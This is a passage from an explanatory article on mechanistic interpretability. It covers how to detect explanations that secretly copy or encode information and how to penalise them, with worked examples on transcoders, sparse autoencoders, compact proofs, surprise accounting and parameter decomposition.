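In the example, reviews that start with "The" might be positive half the time, but reviews for which the selector chose "The" are always positive. They also proved that existing scores, including Jethani and colleagues', do not always rank encoding explanations below non-encoding ones.

Using more than one score helps detect copying. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare two common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much support for the prediction is lost when only the selected parts remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those parts are deleted. With the jointly trained predictor, "The" looks completely sufficient. But deleting it from the review would hardly affect an ordinary classifier,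 so its comprehensiveness is close to zero. Shanklin and colleagues show that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

For a transcoder, the written description of each latent takes the place of the selected words. The outside reader is a language model, like the one in Paulo and Belrose's rewriting experiment, that predicts each latent's strength from its description. If the model being interpreted runs well on the true strengths but badly on the predicted ones, the latents carry information that the descriptions leave out. The test can't distinguish a hidden code from a vague description or a weak reader. It may also miss a code if the outside reader shares the original reader's habits.

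### The four tests on one transcoder

Suppose a transcoder with a skip connection replaces one MLP, and an error term makes the total match the MLP's output exactly. The original model's loss is 3.00, and it rises to 3.20 when the MLP always gives its average output, so the variation in the MLP's output lowers the loss by 0.20. For simplicity, assume the features, the skip and the error vary independently and contribute 35%, 45% and 20% of the output's variance.

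| What remains active (the rest is at its average) | FVU | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Features, skip and error | 0 | 3.00 |
| Features and skip | 0.20 | 3.04 |
| Features only | 0.65 | 3.12 |
| Skip only | 0.55 | 3.10 |

Removing the error term makes the match imperfect. Removing the skip connection as well adds 0.08 to the loss. An equally large change along a realistic direction adds only 0.03, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the increase. The skip connection alone does better than the features alone.

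The analyst then trains the same design on a randomised copy of the network. The features' automated interpretability score is 0.74 on the copy and 0.80 on the real model, so only the 0.06 difference can count as evidence of learned structure.

Next, intervening on an earlier feature moves the original MLP's output by (10, 0). In the transcoder, the features contribute (3, 4) to the response and the skip contributes (6, 0). Their sum, (9, 4), has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the original response, but the features alone reach only 0.60. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the skip, and the features also add movement along the second axis that the original doesn't have.

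Finally, the analyst keeps the skip and replaces the latents' strengths with predictions from their descriptions. The loss is 3.09, compared with 3.10 for the skip alone, so the descriptions recover 0.01 of the 0.20 by which the MLP lowers the loss.

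## How can copying be penalised?

The tests so far detect copying after someone has built an explanation. A scoring rule could discourage copying from the start by penalising an explanation for all the information a reader needs to reproduce what it covers, including the parts nobody understands. The usual unit is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer, and the total number of bits is the explanation's description length. The minimum description length principle is to choose the explanation with the smallest total.

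### The bill for one token

Suppose a transcoder with 16,384 features replaces an MLP in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. An analyst wants to tell a colleague what the MLP produced on one token, where 60 features are active. Picking one feature out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and another 8 bits give its strength. The features therefore cost

60 × (14 + 8) = 1,320 bits

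The error term is a list of 2,304 numbers. At 4 bits each, they take up 9,216 bits, or 87% of the 10,536-bit total.

The features may still be worth sending, because they make the error smaller. Halving the typical size of a number saves about one bit at the same precision. If the FVU is 0.25, the error is typically half the size of the output's own variation, so sending the output directly would take 5 bits per dimension, or a total of 11,520. Using the features then saves 9% of those bits. With an FVU above about 0.45, sending the features would take more bits than it saves. An explanation with no features, like the empty autoencoder, needs the full 11,520 bits.

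A skip connection is harder to price, because the colleague needs its matrix only once.

| Part | Cost for each token | Numbers to send once |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 1,320 bits | 75.5 million |
| Error term | 9,216 bits | none |
| Skip matrix | none, if the colleague has the layer's input | 5.3 million |
| Original MLP, for comparison | none, if the colleague has the layer's input | 63.7 million |

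At 8 bits per number, the skip matrix takes about 42 million bits. That is 42 bits per token over a million tokens but only about 0.04 over a billion, so bits sent once should be reported separately from bits sent for every token. The colleague also needs the layer's input to use the skip. If nobody has broken that input into features, sending it at 4 bits per dimension takes another 9,216 bits per token. The table also shows a problem for transcoders, since this one contains more numbers than the MLP it replaces.

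### Choosing an autoencoder by its total bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose between SAEs. For an SAE with D features and B bits per strength, the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary usually lowers L0, but identifying each active feature takes more bits. A public SAE for GPT-2 has about 65 of its 25,000 features active, and sending their identities and strengths takes 1,405 bits at 7 bits per strength. Sending GPT-2's 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

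The formula also penalises the lookup table, which has an ideal L0 of 1. With one feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens, naming the right feature takes about 1,999 bits. The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, but its formula adds the 7, giving about 2,006 bits. The SAE still needs fewer bits than that.

However, the SAE misses 7% of the variance while the other two descriptions miss nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it matters a lot for copying. If the error is spread evenly over the dimensions, sending it at the same precision would take roughly 3,900 bits. The SAE and its error would then take about 5,300 bits, hardly less than the original coordinates, so nearly all of the apparent compression comes from leaving out the error.

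Ayonrinde and colleagues set a limit on error, train many SAEs that meet it, and choose the one with the shortest description in bits. On images of handwritten digits, the densest SAEs learned tiny fragments, and the sparsest learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The chosen SAE learned pen strokes that many digits share.

Their more exact measure uses entropy, the average number of bits needed when common outcomes get short codes. This can discourage an SAE from splitting features needlessly. Suppose that A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, independently. An SAE can learn A and B, or it can learn "only A", "only B" and "both". The second dictionary has a lower L0 (0.19 rather than 0.20), but it needs more bits per token to record which features are active (0.954 rather than 0.938). If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the dictionary with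 "both" needs only 0.685 bits, while the dictionary with just A and B still needs 0.938.

This method does not penalise error within the tolerance. It penalises dictionaries that are too dense or too large, but penalises the opaque remainder only if the analyst includes it in the calculation.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, score an explanation by what it helps to prove. The aim is a guarantee of the form

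average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

with b as high as possible and the proof as short as possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

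A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs. This is the extreme case of copying, since it uses the whole model and no understanding of it, and it is penalised for its length. A shorter proof separately analyses the model's attention, its copying of numbers, and the direct path around the attention head. It relies on a theorem that such a model is correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers.

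The table also gives "unexplained dimensions", the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
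| The same, without a trick for adding two bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Understanding the three paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowered the guarantee much more, and some short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

The difficulty comes from parts without known structure. A prover can either calculate what such a part does in every case, which lengthens the proof, or assume the worst, which weakens the guarantee. The matrix behind the attention scores is dominated by one component, about 620 times stronger than the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that form it and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Such errors would compound across the layers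 of a larger model. The method therefore penalises an opaque part heavily even when that part is harmless noise.

### Counting the surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC proposes assuming that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. People reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. The score is

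total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

One part of the total surprise counts the free choices in the explanation, and the other measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The circuit's two halves read the same inputs and feed a final OR gate.

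| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so the final OR must be TRUE. The third row shows why a partial account can look nearly worthless. The account there uses 15 bits and saves about as many, but the next step depends on it.

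"The output is always TRUE" would be a shorter description of the behaviour, but it doesn't describe the gates, so their agreement remains as surprising as before. Copying is penalised for a similar reason. If an explanation of an MLP includes a matrix of 5.3 million numbers, those numbers must be counted as free choices, unless a pattern in them allows a shorter statement.

A copy can still score best when no alternative has lower total surprise, and in that case ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of memorised facts. That may be right about the model, since some facts have no deeper pattern, but it doesn't make the table easier to read. ARC has also produced an explanation of this type for the largest-of-four model, and its accuracy estimates are much closer to the truth than the proofs' guarantees. ARC hopes eventually to train explanations of large networks to minimise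 total surprise.

### Charging for parts, wiring and meaning

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the bill differently. They treat a model as a diagram of components joined by wires, and define its compositional description length as

L(wiring) + L(component 1) + L(component 2) + … + L(interpretation)

The last term is the length of the description needed to relate the components to concepts people have. The sum is provably an upper limit on the length of the shortest statement of the explanation. An analyst can therefore shorten the explanation by restructuring the model, provided its behaviour stays the same. Splitting a large component into simple ones helps if it shortens the description of the components by more than it lengthens the description of the wiring.

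This scheme comes closest to penalising opacity itself. The explanation of each component must contain enough detail to rebuild what the component does, within a set tolerance. Calling a skip matrix "a linear function" is true but fails, because nobody could recover the matrix from those words. Paulo and Belrose's rewritten layer shows how hard this standard would be to meet for transcoder features, whose written descriptions were not enough even to predict when the features were active.

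However, Gauderis and colleagues allow partial interpretations, and the requirement covers only the components that an interpretation explains. An analyst could therefore leave the skip matrix unexplained and add only its numbers to the description length. There is also no agreed measure of how hard a structure is to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier, so that compression and understanding improve together. This can guarantee better explanations only if the analyst already knows which structures those are. The paper does not test its theory on a trained model.

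### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition uses similar charges to find the parts in the first place. It divides the model's own weights, so the parts must add up to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach with three requirements. The components must sum to the network's weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. Their measure of complexity is

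Σ rank(component c in layer l)

added up over the components in use and all layers. Training estimates how much each component affects the output on an input, keeps only the most influential ones, and adjusts them until they reproduce that output. A smoother quantity stands in for rank, which gradient methods can't reduce directly.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks with a small error, including mechanisms spread across layers, but it often needed extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues treated the network's biases (the constants it adds at each layer) as a single component that is always active. Their penalty depends partly on how a network is laid out, because the same computation can have a higher total rank when it is spread over several layers.

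According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a later version called stochastic parameter decomposition made the method more practical by using pieces of rank one and learning which of them each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

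W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction v and writes along one direction u. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so it acts as an error term. But training requires the pieces to reproduce the model's output whether Δ is present, partly present or absent, and a separate penalty keeps Δ small.

### A lookup table made of weights

Without a penalty for complexity, the entire network could be a single component, which sums to the original and uses one component per input. A less obvious way to cheat is to invent one component for each training input that produces the right output on that input alone. One further component holds the original weights minus all the invented ones, and the decomposition marks it as unnecessary on every input. The components sum correctly, only one is in use at a time, and every training output is right. But the components in use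 don't show how the network works, and the network itself is in the component marked as unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring the output to stay intact whichever unnecessary components are switched on. If switching on the component for one input ruins the output on another, the decomposition fails. They train against random combinations and combinations optimised to damage the output as much as possible.

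A further penalty separates unrelated computations that share one piece. A piece that is necessary on n of N tokens costs

(n/N) · log₂(1 + n)

For 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 4.48 for one piece that 500 tokens need, but 3.99 in total for two pieces that are each needed by 250 tokens. Like the frequency penalty for dense latents, this formula favours splitting whether or not the resulting pieces mean anything. Here, the test with combinations limits needless splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra features.

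### What the decomposition recovers

The main decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and an average token needs 205 of them. The table shows how well the model predicts text without Δ. The percentages show how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
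| Necessary pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These results cover every weight matrix except those that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions, so they include attention. The 10% figure for GPT-4 came from replacing the activations at one layer, though percentages for models of such different sizes aren't strictly comparable. In these results, a 0.01 rise in the loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute.

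The unnecessary pieces can still affect the output. In a search for the most damaging combination of them, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but think complete robustness is too much to require. Each unused circuit adds a little noise, which normally cancels out, but an adversary can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. Worst cases cause the same problem for compact proofs.

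The decomposition also uses a separate, opaque neural network to decide which pieces each token needs, and the penalties don't cover that network. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study, and it can read later tokens as well as earlier ones. In principle, it could pass on information through its choice of pieces, as the selector did with film reviews. Requiring the output to be preserved when other pieces are switched on makes this harder. An analyst can also check a particular choice by running the model, without trusting the network, but no one has explained how the network chooses.

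The pieces also don't explain what happens when they combine at a neuron's nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show influence between pieces but can't produce an output without the original model.

Several decompositions may also satisfy the same penalties. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) addresses this by tying each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, and demonstrates the method on Qwen-3-8B. This reduces the number of possible decompositions, but any flaws in the features may carry over to the result.

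### Short is not the same as readable or true

Description length measures how much information must be sent, regardless of whether anyone understands it. In the Gemma example, a feature takes 22 bits whether or not anyone can interpret it. A pair of opposite dense latents that copies one coordinate adds at most 22 bits, less than 2% of the total for the features. The penalty works best against copying that takes many bits, such as error vectors. It is very small for a small opaque part, even if the model depends on that part.

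Compressing an explanation can also make it harder to follow, just as a compressed text file is harder to read. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately and then combine the meanings. Bushnaq and colleagues call their penalties proxies, because a short list of weights doesn't guarantee a short account of the computation.

The number of bits also depends on the code. Some of the 1,320 bits in the Gemma example encode the order in which the analyst lists the features, which carries no information. A code for unordered sets needs about 568 bits to identify the 60 features instead of 840, which cuts the total by a fifth without changing the explanation. Sending the error at 2 bits per dimension instead of 4 halves the number of bits it needs. Two explanations are comparable only if the analyst uses the same code and precision for both.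 Ideally, the analyst chooses these before seeing the results.

A heavy penalty can favour an explanation that is simple but incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues used a penalty to find a graph of just 14 pieces to explain how their model closes an angle bracket. Removing two of them cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, so the graph includes pieces that the model relies on. But they note that the full computation is far more intricate.

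The penalty can also favour a false explanation. Suppose the true rule takes 40 bits to state and needs 5 bits of corrections per thousand cases, while a false one takes 15 bits and needs 20. After 1,000 cases the false rule has the shorter total, at 35 bits against 45. After 2,000 it has the longer one, at 55 against 50. More data helps here because the two rules make different mistakes. When two explanations agree on all the data, as Olah's memorising transcoder and the original layer did, the penalty favours the shorter one however much text the analyst adds. If that explanation is false, only an intervention can show it.
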